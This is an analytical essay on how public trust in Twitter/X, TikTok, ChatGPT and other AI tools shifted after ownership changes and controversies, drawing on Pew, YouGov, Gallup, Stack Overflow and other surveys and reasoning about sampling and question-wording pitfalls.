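Republicans had their own reason to be pleased with the changes. In 2021, 61% of Republican users and 6% of Democratic users thought that Twitter's banning of users was a major problem, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics*. Musk then restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. By 2025, 18% of Republican users and 33% of Democratic users thought so. A Republican who had distrusted Twitter because it banned people like them and a Democrat who had trusted it to keep abusive accounts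 out could both have had calibrated trust, since each may have been right about whether Twitter did what they wanted.

But the two parties also disagreed about things that should depend less on taste. In 2023, 65% of Democratic users and 29% of Republican users called harassment a major problem on the site. That gap of 36 points was up from nine in 2021. People may well have had different experiences, since trolls target some users more than others. Yet Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*, from 2024, found that Democratic users were slightly more likely than Republicans to describe the political posts they saw as mostly liberal (22% against 16%). Feeds full of conservative posts therefore can't be the main reason for Democrats' low opinion of the platform that year. Their opinion of its owner is an obvious possible reason.

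### Who left

In the COVID States Project's surveys, the share of adults who used Twitter fell from 32.4% before the sale to 29.5% two or three months after it. The researchers say Democrats, whose use fell from 38% to 33%, drove the decline. If Democrats were about a third of the sample, they would account for only about 1.7 points of the 2.9-point decline, so use must have fallen among other people too.

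Comparisons over longer periods also find that the users who quit Twitter leaned left. Serlin and Yorgason tracked individual users from 2021 to 2024 with Pew's American Trends Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, and found that liberals were substantially more likely to leave. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared two national election surveys and found that Twitter had lost Democratic users but kept its Republican ones.

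The change in who posted was far larger. Törnberg estimates that in 2020, Democrats led Republicans by about 45 points among Twitter users weighted by how often they posted about politics. By 2024, Republicans had a small lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. Many Democrats still visited the site but had stopped posting about politics. The exact size of the swing is uncertain because this calculation gives most of the weight to a few very active people. The comparison also begins two years before the sale. Still, a platform can evidently keep most of its audience while the group of people who post on it changes greatly.

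Pew Research Center found that a fifth of American adults on Twitter had written 98% of all tweets by American adults since Musk bought it. Most highly active users stayed, but they posted less often.

*To quit or not to quit Twitter?* (Mak, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link between distrust and leaving Twitter. The study surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans in two waves. Democrats judged both the takeover and Trump's return more harshly than Republicans did. People who distrusted Musk, disagreed with restoring Trump's account or expected the takeover to do harm were more likely to say they would use Twitter less in the long run, but they were no more likely to have actually cut back. Social groups did not clearly differ in how likely they were to move to another platform.

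Mak and colleagues call this "lagging resistance", and timing is probably part of the explanation. The surveys that showed liberals leaving covered several years, which gave people much longer to act on their intentions. The number who left early was also small. If Democrats' use fell from 38% to 33%, only about one in eight Democratic users had left, so a panel with a few hundred Twitter users would include too few people who left to compare groups reliably. People can also stop using Twitter without moving to another platform, and a question about migration would not count them.

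People who distrust a social network may still have good reasons to stay, because their friends, readers or customers are there and moving is only worthwhile if enough of them move too. In the spring of 2023, Pew found that six in ten recent Twitter users had taken a break from it, while a quarter thought they were unlikely to be using it a year later. *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky* (2025) describes how people who tried alternatives often returned to Twitter or used both, and how its audience kept journalists in particular from leaving fully. People can stop using a map app or a chatbot without needing others to do the same, so continued use is weaker evidence of trust for a social network than for most AI tools.

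### What departures do to an average

Suppose that 50 of a platform's 100 users trust it, and 20 of those who don't trust it leave after a sale. The share of users who trust it has then risen from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), even though nobody has changed their mind.

This matters most for Pew Research Center's surveys, which have asked since 2021 whether Twitter is mostly good or mostly bad for American democracy. Pew put the question only to people who were using Twitter at the time. The 2021 and 2023 figures come from Pew's report on its March 2023 survey, and the others from its later reports.

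| Users who said Twitter was mostly… | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for democracy, Republicans | 17% | 43% | 53% | 58% |
| Good for democracy, Democrats | 47% | 24% | 26% | 17% |
| Bad for democracy, Republicans | 60% | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| Bad for democracy, Democrats | 28% | 35% | 39% | 53% |

People's views on whether a site is good for democracy are a reasonable sign of whether they think the company means well, and the reversal in those views is very large. They are not quite a measure of trust, since a person could think Twitter harms the country and still rely on it for football scores.

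The share of Republican users who thought Twitter was good for democracy rose from 17% to 43%, and many of them must have changed their minds. For departures alone to explain the rise, about 60% of Republican users would have had to leave, all of them people who didn't think Twitter was good for democracy. New arrivals alone would have had to increase the number of Republican users by nearly half, and all of them would have had to think it was. Törnberg found no sign of either. A steady replacement of critics by admirers could explain part of the rise, but to explain all of it, about a quarter of all Republican users would have had to be replaced within two years.

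Among Democrats, departures have the opposite effect and hide part of the decline. Suppose that 13% of Democratic users had left by early 2023, as the COVID States figures imply, and that none of them thought Twitter was good for democracy. If they had stayed, the 2023 figure would have been 21% instead of 24%. The distortion is therefore modest, at least in the first few months, but it could be larger by 2025, after more people had left. Serlin and Yorgason's comparison of the same people in 2021 and 2024 confirms that liberals became less likely to see Twitter as good for democracy, so the decline among Democrats was not just a change in who answered.

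A change in the party mix of users also affects the total. MediaPost's *Opinions About Elon Musk's Takeover Of Twitter Vary By Political Party* gives Pew's overall figures, with 37% saying Twitter was good for democracy in 2021 and 32% in 2023. (It describes them as adults, but Pew had asked Twitter users.) By 2024, the total was 38%. Judging by the totals, about a third of users with a party preference were Republicans in 2021 and about 44% were in 2024. With the 2021 mix, the 2024 figure would have been around 35%, a fall of about 2 points since 2021 instead of a rise of 1.

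The same problem affects research on what people post. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) classified the news sites that users linked to during the 2020 and 2024 election campaigns. On Twitter, the share of links going to left-leaning and centre-left sites fell from 64% to 44%. Most of this change seems to have come from people sorting themselves onto different platforms, rather than from individual users moving right. People who were active in both years changed little on average, and when the study combined Twitter's 2024 users with those of Bluesky, a rival network, the result looked much like Twitter in 2020.

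Engagement figures are open to the same doubt. Columbia Business School reports that engagement with 13 fact-checkers' accounts fell by 52% between early 2022 and early 2023. The fact-checkers were posting less, which explains part of the fall, but engagement per post also fell by about a third. Users may have stopped caring about fact-checks, or the feed may have shown their posts less often. It is at least as likely that the people who used to share fact-checks had left Twitter.

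### Trust in X by 2026

The partisan gap had not closed by early 2025. In Pew's survey that February and March, 51% of Republican users said their recent experiences on X had been mostly positive, compared with 20% of Democratic users. The share of Democratic users who thought X was bad for democracy had risen by 14 points in a year, twice as much as between 2021 and 2023. Musk had made his best-known changes to the platform's rules in 2022 and 2023, but more recently he had campaigned for Trump and gone to work in his administration. This timing is some of the better evidence that users were reacting to Musk himself as well as to his decisions about the platform, though an election year also changes what people post, and so what users see.

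Opinion kept shifting for years rather than jumping once. The benchmark would lead us to expect this gradual change if users were learning from experience with the product under its new owner. But the surveys don't show that they were, because users were also getting new evidence about Musk from his political career the whole time.

In the most recent survey, from May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 2,102 adults how trustworthy they found news from various sources. It scored each source by subtracting the percentage who called it untrustworthy from the percentage who called it trustworthy. X scored −21, slightly better than Facebook, which its founder still controls and which scored −24. The average for social media was −15, down from −8 a year earlier, and YouTube was the only big platform with a positive score. Republicans and Democrats were further apart on X and Truth Social, Trump's own network,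 than on any other social media platform, including Facebook.

Musk may not be responsible for all of that division. In the 2026 corporate reputation poll that Axios runs each year with the Harris Poll, the partisan gap was widening for X, but also for Nvidia and Meta, neither of which has been sold (Axios, 2026). Republicans have become friendlier to large technology companies and Democrats more suspicious of them, so some of the gap over X since 2024 would probably have opened under any owner. This trend is less able to explain the reversal between 2021 and early 2023, because the largest changes came in the weeks around the sale.

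## Trust after TikTok's sale and changes of control at AI companies

In January 2026, the US business of the short-video app TikTok passed to a group of investors that few of its users could have named, whereas most Twitter users already had an opinion of Musk when he bought that company. People worried about TikTok's seller, the Chinese company ByteDance, and Congress had passed a law in 2024 to force it to sell TikTok or see the app banned. TikTok is also closer to an AI tool than Twitter was, because an algorithm picks most of what its users watch.

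### What changed hands

The official announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists a dozen investors. The private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle, and the Emirati investment firm MGX manage the venture and hold 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, which makes it the largest single shareholder (Trivium China, *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation*, 2026).

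The joint venture controls Americans' data and decides which posts to remove, while TikTok's global business still runs advertising, marketing and e-commerce. The joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, came from TikTok, and TikTok's global chief executive sits on its board, whereas Musk fired Twitter's top executives. By the benchmark for a change of owner, TikTok's old record deserved more weight after its sale than Twitter's did after Musk bought it.

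The announcement also promised that the venture would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. In a May 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that ByteDance was still licensing the algorithm to the venture and that the venture had published no timetable for the retraining. The letter also cites an estimate that reviewing TikTok's roughly two billion lines of source code would take three years. The feed may therefore have changed very little in the first months, which would have given users little reason to revise their competence trust.

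TikTok's privacy terms changed immediately after the sale. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, found that on January 23 TikTok gave the United States its own version of the terms. The new privacy policy covered what people type into TikTok's AI features, what they do on websites they open inside the app, and information from sellers and payment providers. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) scored the 2024 and 2026 policies and found a clear decline in transparency and user protection. The main reason was that the 2024 policy had let other companies in the group view user data remotely only "as needed", and the 2026 policy dropped that limit. These changes gave users who read the new terms a decent reason to lose some integrity trust.

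### Deletions and daily use

US uninstalls of TikTok rose by about 150% after news of the joint venture, The Keyword reported, based on data from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Over the whole week from January 22 to 28, daily uninstalls averaged 195% above the previous 90 days, almost three times the usual number, according to Digiday's *Why TikTok still faces an uphill battle in the U.S*. Daily uninstalls began to fall on January 29 but stayed above their earlier level.

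Use of the app hardly fell. Similarweb, another analytics company, estimated that TikTok's daily US users dropped 4–7%, from the usual 92 million to between 86 and 88 million, then climbed back above 90 million by early February (Gülen, 2026).

The two figures are compatible because few users delete the app on a normal day. Suppose one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day. If deletions almost triple for a week, the app loses about 14 extra users in every 1,000, or 1.4%. Some of them will also come back. Apptopia, which tracks app use, counts people as lapsed after 30 days without opening an app, and it found that as more TikTok users lapsed, more lapsed users also returned. A reported 195% rise in deletions can therefore mean a small loss of users, but reporters rarely give the base rate readers need to work this out.

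It is also hard to know what people were reacting to, because several things went wrong in the same week. Users had to accept the new privacy terms to keep using the app. Winter weather knocked out a data centre operated by Oracle, disrupting the service. Some users also believed TikTok was suppressing political posts. The Independent reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an investigation, and that his office said it had confirmed cases where content critical of President Trump was suppressed.

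The outage probably explains much of the dip in daily users, since use recovered soon after the service did. It could also explain some deletions, because people often delete and reinstall a broken app to try to fix it. But the outage was over within days, so it is a poor explanation for deletions that were still above normal in February, when the new owners and terms were still in place.

The effect of the new owners is harder to separate from the effect of the new terms, because they arrived together and people read the terms with the owners in mind. Europe may offer a comparison, since Duong and Naidu note that TikTok's policy there had included precise location tracking since October 2025, when ownership had not changed. If Europeans did not delete the app in unusual numbers that month, the location clause alone is unlikely to have driven Americans away in January.

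TikTok's ownership also played some part in both the outage and the censorship claims. Oracle part-owned TikTok and operated the data centre that failed, so the outage was some evidence about the new owners' competence. A user whose political video failed to appear could blame either a broken server or a Trump-friendly owner, and someone who already distrusted the owner would be quicker to suspect censorship. The Independent notes that TikTok had faced similar accusations before, when the suspected beneficiary was the Chinese government.

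In a February 2025 survey described in Forrester's *The Tale Of Turmoil Ends*, 67% of US TikTok users planned to keep using the app whoever bought it, but only 43% thought a purchase by Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, would be a positive outcome. So at least 24% planned to stay without seeing Ellison's ownership as positive, which is reliance without much trust. Forrester's figures don't show whether 43% is low for Ellison in particular or ordinary for any billionaire.

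A third of users did not commit to staying, but daily use fell by at most 7% and soon recovered most of that loss. New or returning users may have replaced some of those who left. As at Twitter, behaviour changed less than users' stated intentions suggested.

### Trust in TikTok later in 2026

Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) appeared two months after the sale, but all its surveys came before the sale, which makes them useful as a baseline. The share of adults who used TikTok grew from 21% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, while support for banning it fell from 50% to 34% between 2023 and 2025. People who wanted a ban tended to cite data security and Chinese ownership. The sale at least partly met their objection, so their trust should have risen if they believed the new arrangement kept ByteDance out.

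Overall, trust in news on TikTok didn't rise. The table gives net trust (the trustworthy share minus the untrustworthy share). The 2024 figures come from RealClearPolling's *Most Trusted New Sources in 2025* (2025), and the later ones come from YouGov (2025) and its May 2026 successor.

| Platform | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −35 | −26 | −32 |
| X | −18 | −15 | −21 |
| YouTube | +1 | +12 | +7 |

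TikTok's trust score fell 6 points in the year of its sale, and it was the least trusted platform in the survey. But X also lost 6 points and YouTube lost 5 without being sold, and the average platform lost 7, so TikTok's drop may not reflect distrust of its new owners. Its score was also still slightly higher than in 2024, when ByteDance controlled it.

In the same survey, Democrats' net trust in news from CBS, a television network that also had new owners, fell by 32 points in a year, compared with an average fall of 6 points for all the outlets. CBS's parent company had merged in August 2025 with a company run by David Ellison, Larry Ellison's son, and CBS News later got a new editor-in-chief. YouGov's question can therefore detect a strong reaction around a change of owner, and TikTok's overall score moved by far less. A rise in trust in TikTok among Republicans could have offset a fall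 among Democrats, as happened at Twitter, although in May 2026 Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to trust news there.

The annual Axios Harris reputation poll gives a different picture. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) lists TikTok among the companies with a widening partisan gap, and The Washington Times (2026) describes that gap as leaning Republican. But Harris asked people to rate TikTok as a company, while YouGov asked about the news people see there, most of which comes from other users. A Democrat could think worse of the company and still trust the people they follow on it. It is also unclear whether the sale widened the gap, since partisan views of large technology companies have shifted more broadly.

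*1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew survey in which 20% of US adults regularly got news on TikTok, the same share as in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 43% to 39%. Both figures include people who don't use TikTok, so users leaving the platform can't make them look better, as could happen with Pew's figures for Twitter users.

The overall share had risen by three or four points every year since 2020, so its failure to rise this time broke the trend. If the sale stopped the growth, TikTok's share is about three points lower than it would otherwise have been. However, Apptopia found that TikTok's daily US use was already shrinking in 2025, before the new owners took over, and an app that most young adults already use has less room to grow.

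### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

People can also turn against an AI company over a decision that changes neither its owner nor its product. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let its chatbot Claude be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Defense Department had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's.

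Sensor Tower (2026) found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT almost quadrupled from Friday to Saturday. Over the first four days, they averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775% that Saturday and that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country.

ChatGPT's answers were presumably as good on Saturday as on Friday, so users were reacting to the company's conduct, which is mainly a matter of integrity trust. Deletions rose about as much as TikTok's did. A dispute over values can evidently triple an app's uninstalls without new terms of service, which makes it more plausible that TikTok's new owners, and not just its outage, drove people to delete it.

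People who switched to Claude treated the problem as OpenAI's alone, since they wouldn't have installed another chatbot if they had decided that AI in general was untrustworthy. This was reasonable, because a company's dealings with the military reveal very little about a rival that has just refused similar work. But other people may have given up on chatbots altogether, and the data would count them only as deletions, without distinguishing them from people who switched. Publicity must also account for some of the downloads, since Claude was in the news all weekend.

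It is less clear that the two companies deserved such different reactions. If their red lines really were similar, someone who cared only about surveillance and weapons had little reason to prefer one company to the other. Users may have doubted that OpenAI would keep to its limits, or objected to it stepping in within hours of a rival's punishment. Deletions and reviews don't show which of these motives users had, and neither measures trust directly.

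There is also little sign that ChatGPT lost a large part of its audience. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* puts its daily mobile users worldwide at 250.5 million despite the protest. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, or one for every 25,000 of those users. ContentGrip also reports that Claude's web traffic grew by 43% in a month and by nearly 300% in a year. Those figures imply that traffic was already growing by about 10% a month before the latest jump, so Claude would probably have gained some users that month anyway.

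### Restructurings, mergers and a flotation

OpenAI has also changed its legal form. It began as a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" arm in 2019 that limited investors' returns, and in October 2025 turned that arm into a more conventional for-profit company that the nonprofit still controls. The Washington Times writes that public sentiment towards OpenAI has worsened partly because of its shift towards profit, but gives no supporting data. It cites the capped-profit structure, which is unlikely to have caused a recent change in opinion because it was already three years old when ChatGPT came out, and most people never knew OpenAI without it.

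The reputation scores suggest that party politics matters more than OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. People on the left might be somewhat angrier about the broken nonprofit promise, but the gap also widened at Nvidia and Meta, which had never been nonprofits. Two scores taken two years apart can't isolate the effect of the October 2025 restructuring. To measure that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after it.

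The poll's timing also limits what it can show about the Pentagon dispute. People rated the companies between February 13 and March 3, so only the last few days of interviews came after OpenAI's deal (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's 68th place and 12-point gap therefore mostly reflect opinion from before the protest. For the same reason, Anthropic's 15th place and 1-point gap are weak evidence that its quarrel with Trump did it no harm among Republicans. About 325 people rated each company, perhaps 100 from each party, so a few points of any gap could be chance.

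xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, merged first with X and then with SpaceX. Musk already controlled all three companies, so users who knew that had almost no reason to revise their integrity trust in any of them. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could give users more reason to reconsider, because it brought in outside shareholders who may want faster growth. Researchers could compare the Harris ratings from early 2026 with next year's to look for an effect, although much else will have happened to Anthropic in between.

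An experiment could remove most of these difficulties. Researchers would show everyone identical answers from an AI tool, but randomly vary what they said about which company owned it or which country it came from. They would need to ask separately whether the answers were accurate and whether the maker was honest. If a disliked owner lowered only the honesty rating, people would be judging integrity separately from competence. If both ratings fell, the owner's name would be affecting how people judged answers they could check for themselves.

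### One owner, several products

Musk's companies provide a test of whether people who distrust an owner also distrust everything he owns. Axios (2025) reports that in the Harris ranking of America's 100 most visible companies, his carmaker Tesla fell from 8th place in 2021 to 63rd in 2024 and 95th in 2025. It came last for "character" and near the bottom for "ethics". Republicans thought better of Musk's companies than Democrats did.

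Fortune (2025) traces Tesla's decline to Musk's entry into partisan politics with the purchase of Twitter. The timing fits, and so does the low score for character, if people were judging Musk. A general dislike of car companies can't explain the decline, because six other carmakers ranked higher, the lowest of them Ford at 60th. But Tesla also had commercial troubles in those years, and ranks can exaggerate a change, because companies in the middle of the list may have nearly equal scores.

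SpaceX is better evidence, since its reputation score fell by a similar amount between 2024 and 2025. It has very little in common with Tesla apart from its owner, so Tesla's ageing models or price cuts shouldn't have affected it. People's view of Musk himself seems to have carried over, and his political activity that year is the most likely reason. These ratings don't isolate any effect of how he ran X.

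The damage was not permanent. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) names Tesla among the companies with the biggest gains in reputation, even though Musk still ran it. He had left Trump's administration in May 2025, and people may have been reacting to his political role more than to his ownership. A company ranked 95th out of 100 also has far more room to rise than to fall. Over roughly the same year, net trust in news on X fell by 6 points. If opinion of Musk had been the main influence on both Tesla's reputation and trust in news on X, the two should have moved together.

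A company's existing reputation could also affect how people receive its new AI products. In the 2024 poll, Nvidia scored 81.2 and OpenAI 71.8, while ByteDance scored 60.7, Meta scored 59.6, and X ranked second to last. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) bases its title on these scores, but respondents rated each company as a whole, not its AI, so someone who dislikes Facebook may have no view of Meta's chatbot or may use it daily.

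Musk's reputation should affect trust in Grok more than trust in other AI tools, because people come across Grok on X, which he owns, often while reading his posts. Tesla's and SpaceX's ratings suggest that Democrats would start with less trust in Grok's integrity than in that of a similar chatbot from another company. The ratings don't show how much less they would trust its competence. Comparing ratings of Grok and ChatGPT wouldn't show this either, since the two give different answers. A fairer comparison would show two groups the same Grok answers, with Grok's name attached for only one group.

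## Repeated surveys of trust in AI

Researchers can compare trust in AI before and after an event such as a crash or a sale. But people's views also change gradually as they use chatbots at work, catch some mistakes and read about layoffs. Pollsters can track these gradual changes by asking similar groups of people the same question, in the same words, every year. Most of their questions are about "AI" or the businesses that use it, so the answers are little help in measuring trust in any one tool.

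### Concern and confidence in the United States

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results up to the latest wave, which surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026. The last column, taken from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), shows how many said in other Pew surveys that they used ChatGPT. The wording of the ChatGPT question changed in 2026.

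| Year | More concerned | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. By then, fewer than one in five adults had used ChatGPT, so most of the people who became concerned were probably not reacting to mistakes it had made in their own work. Over the next three years, the share of adults who were concerned hardly changed while the share using ChatGPT more than doubled.

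People can be concerned about AI and still trust it, though. Someone who expects a chatbot to take their job may be very concerned about AI because they think it works.

The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI has been steady since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In 2021, it was 31% among adults under 30. Five of the twelve birth years in that group had been replaced by 2026, but the newcomers could account for the whole rise since 2021 only if about 89% of them were more concerned than excited. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

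Gallup, in a survey with Bentley University, asks a question that is closer to trust. Bentley's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the wording as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" This is mainly a question about integrity trust, and "businesses" includes banks and shops as well as AI developers. According to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), the share of adults who answered "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, when the sample was 3,007 people.

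Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust fell four points to 27%. If the 2026 sample was about the same size as before, that fall is a little more than chance would usually produce. Trust was still higher than in 2023, so this series doesn't show a long decline. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

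Pew also found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, both in 2024 and in February 2026. Over that period, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Errors are unlikely to explain these opposite changes, since chatbots presumably did not start working better for Republicans and worse for Democrats.

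The change from a Democratic to a Republican president between the two surveys is a more plausible explanation. Confidence in the government to regulate AI moved in the same directions. The share with little or no confidence fell by 9 percentage points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. As with Twitter, large changes in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged.

### Developers and a question that kept changing

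Programmers are heavy users of AI, and they can often check its output by running the code. The annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, appears to show that their trust in AI fell sharply as their use of it grew. The figures for use come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of AI output | Who answered the trust question |
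|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | Developers using AI or planning to |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | Developers using AI |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | Nearly everyone, including non-users |

The last column shows that different groups answered the trust question in different years, which undermines the comparison. Stack Overflow (2023) states who answered in the first year, but for 2024 and 2025 this has to be inferred from the number of answers. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered the trust question, about as many as said they currently used AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33,244 people answered it, almost the same number as answered the question on whether they used AI at all. The 2025 figure therefore includes people who had decided against using AI, many of whom presumably don't trust it.

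It is possible to estimate what the figure would have been for users alone. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI. Daily users were 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so together they supplied most of the 32.7% who trusted it:

0.471 × 49 + 0.177 × 30 = 28.4 points

The other 4.3 points came from occasional users and non-users. Users, including occasional ones, made up 78.5% of respondents. If those 4.3 points came only from non-users, 36% of users trusted AI (28.4 ÷ 0.785). If they came only from occasional users, 42% did (32.7 ÷ 0.785). Trust among users therefore fell by 1 to 7 points from 2024, rather than by 10.

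Even that decline could come from new kinds of users, without anyone losing trust. Suppose that 40% of users trusted AI in 2025, and that those who had already used it in 2024 still trusted it at the old rate of 43%. Then about 29% of the new users would have trusted it, which is close to the rate among weekly users.

The share of developers with a favourable opinion of AI tools also seems to have dropped, from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. But in 2024 Stack Overflow apparently asked only developers who used AI or planned to, and in 2025 it included the 16% who did neither. If none of that 16% had a favourable opinion, 71% of the others did, which is close to the 2024 figure. Stack Overflow suggests that trust changed because it introduced a neutral option in 2025. This can't be right, because 27% of respondents had already chosen "neither trust nor distrust" in 2024.

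Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports an enormous recovery, with 87% of respondents having "some level of trust" in AI's output, up from 31%. (The 2025 results say 33%.) This rise comes from new answer options:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
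| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

The most popular answer, checking every result, shows little trust if trust means willingness to depend on something that could fail. Only 23% trusted AI for many tasks. This doesn't mean trust fell from 33% to 23%, because someone who "somewhat trusts" AI could truthfully have picked any of four answers in 2026.

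It is even unclear whether opinions of AI improved in 2026. The favourable share rose from 60% in 2025 to 62%, but fewer than 1% of those answering the 2026 trust question said that they were unsure or did not use AI, which suggests that few non-users answered it. If few non-users answered the question about favourable opinions either, the comparable 2025 figure is roughly 70%, and opinion got worse.

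The sample has also shrunk, from about 65,000 people in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who are happy to ask a chatbot are probably the most likely to have stopped using the site, which would leave a more sceptical sample, much as departures changed the average opinion of Twitter's users.

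### Why use rises without trust

In American surveys, use of AI has grown quickly, while stated trust and concern have stayed roughly level since 2023, with a recent worsening among young people. The surveys give much less support to the usual claim that trust has fallen generally over a long period.

Errors must have reduced trust in AI somewhat, because people notice them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite". But Gallup found that people's view of what AI can do improved slightly, when it should have got worse if errors were the main influence on public opinion. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 percentage points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. AI improved greatly in those years, so opinion moved in the right direction. The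 share who thought AI did more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), after dipping to 31% in 2025.

Users also report mostly good results. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity, 5% said chatbots hurt it and 14% said neither. The 30% is about six in ten chatbot users. People can find chatbots helpful and still worry about how the technology will affect everyone else.

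Worry about jobs fits the pattern by age better. The share of respondents who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The table compares that rise with the change in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, change 2024–2026 | More concerned than excited, change 2024–2026 |
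|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The four age groups rank in the same order by change on both measures. Adults under 30 had the largest increase on each, while those aged 50 to 64 had the smallest increase in worry about jobs and were the only group to become less concerned about AI. This is suggestive, but there are only four groups, and general pessimism about AI could have raised both measures. Gallup's figures fit this pattern less well. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 9 points in one year, to 84%, much more than Pew found over two years among a similar age group.

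People also need less trust to use a chatbot than to ride in a driverless car, because they can check what it tells them. AI Directory (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 51% of Americans used AI for research and 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. At least 30% of adults were therefore using it for research without trusting its information most of the time. In the same poll, 49% trusted it "some of the time", which is sensible for a tool that is reliable on some questions and not on others.

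Developers seem to choose tasks for AI by whether they can catch its mistakes in time. In 2026, 67% of those who used AI in development had it write code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers can spot a mistake in familiar code before it does any harm, while a mistake on a live system may reach customers first.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that two in three employees relied on AI output without evaluating it. Over half had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some of these employees would presumably tell a pollster that they were wary of AI, so low stated trust does little to stop people from relying on it too much.

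### Richer and poorer countries

The Melbourne survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The announcement describes more than half of people as "unwilling" to trust AI, but the study calls 54% "wary", a group that seems to include people who were merely unsure.

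| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept their use | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly and intentionally | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |

In this comparison, people trust AI more where they use it more. Among developers, daily users also trust AI more than weekly users do. But the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026 without any rise in confidence in AI companies. One reason for the difference is that people who already trust AI choose to use it more, so use and trust are linked in any single survey. A government or employer therefore might not raise trust by getting more people to use AI.

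The gap between economies may also partly reflect who answered. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among people who were younger, better educated, better paid or trained in AI, so a sample with more such people would show higher trust. The link with age no longer seems to hold everywhere. By 2026, Americans under 30 were the age group least likely to trust businesses with AI, although younger adults were still the heaviest users of ChatGPT. Young Americans may have lost more trust in those businesses than in AI systems themselves.

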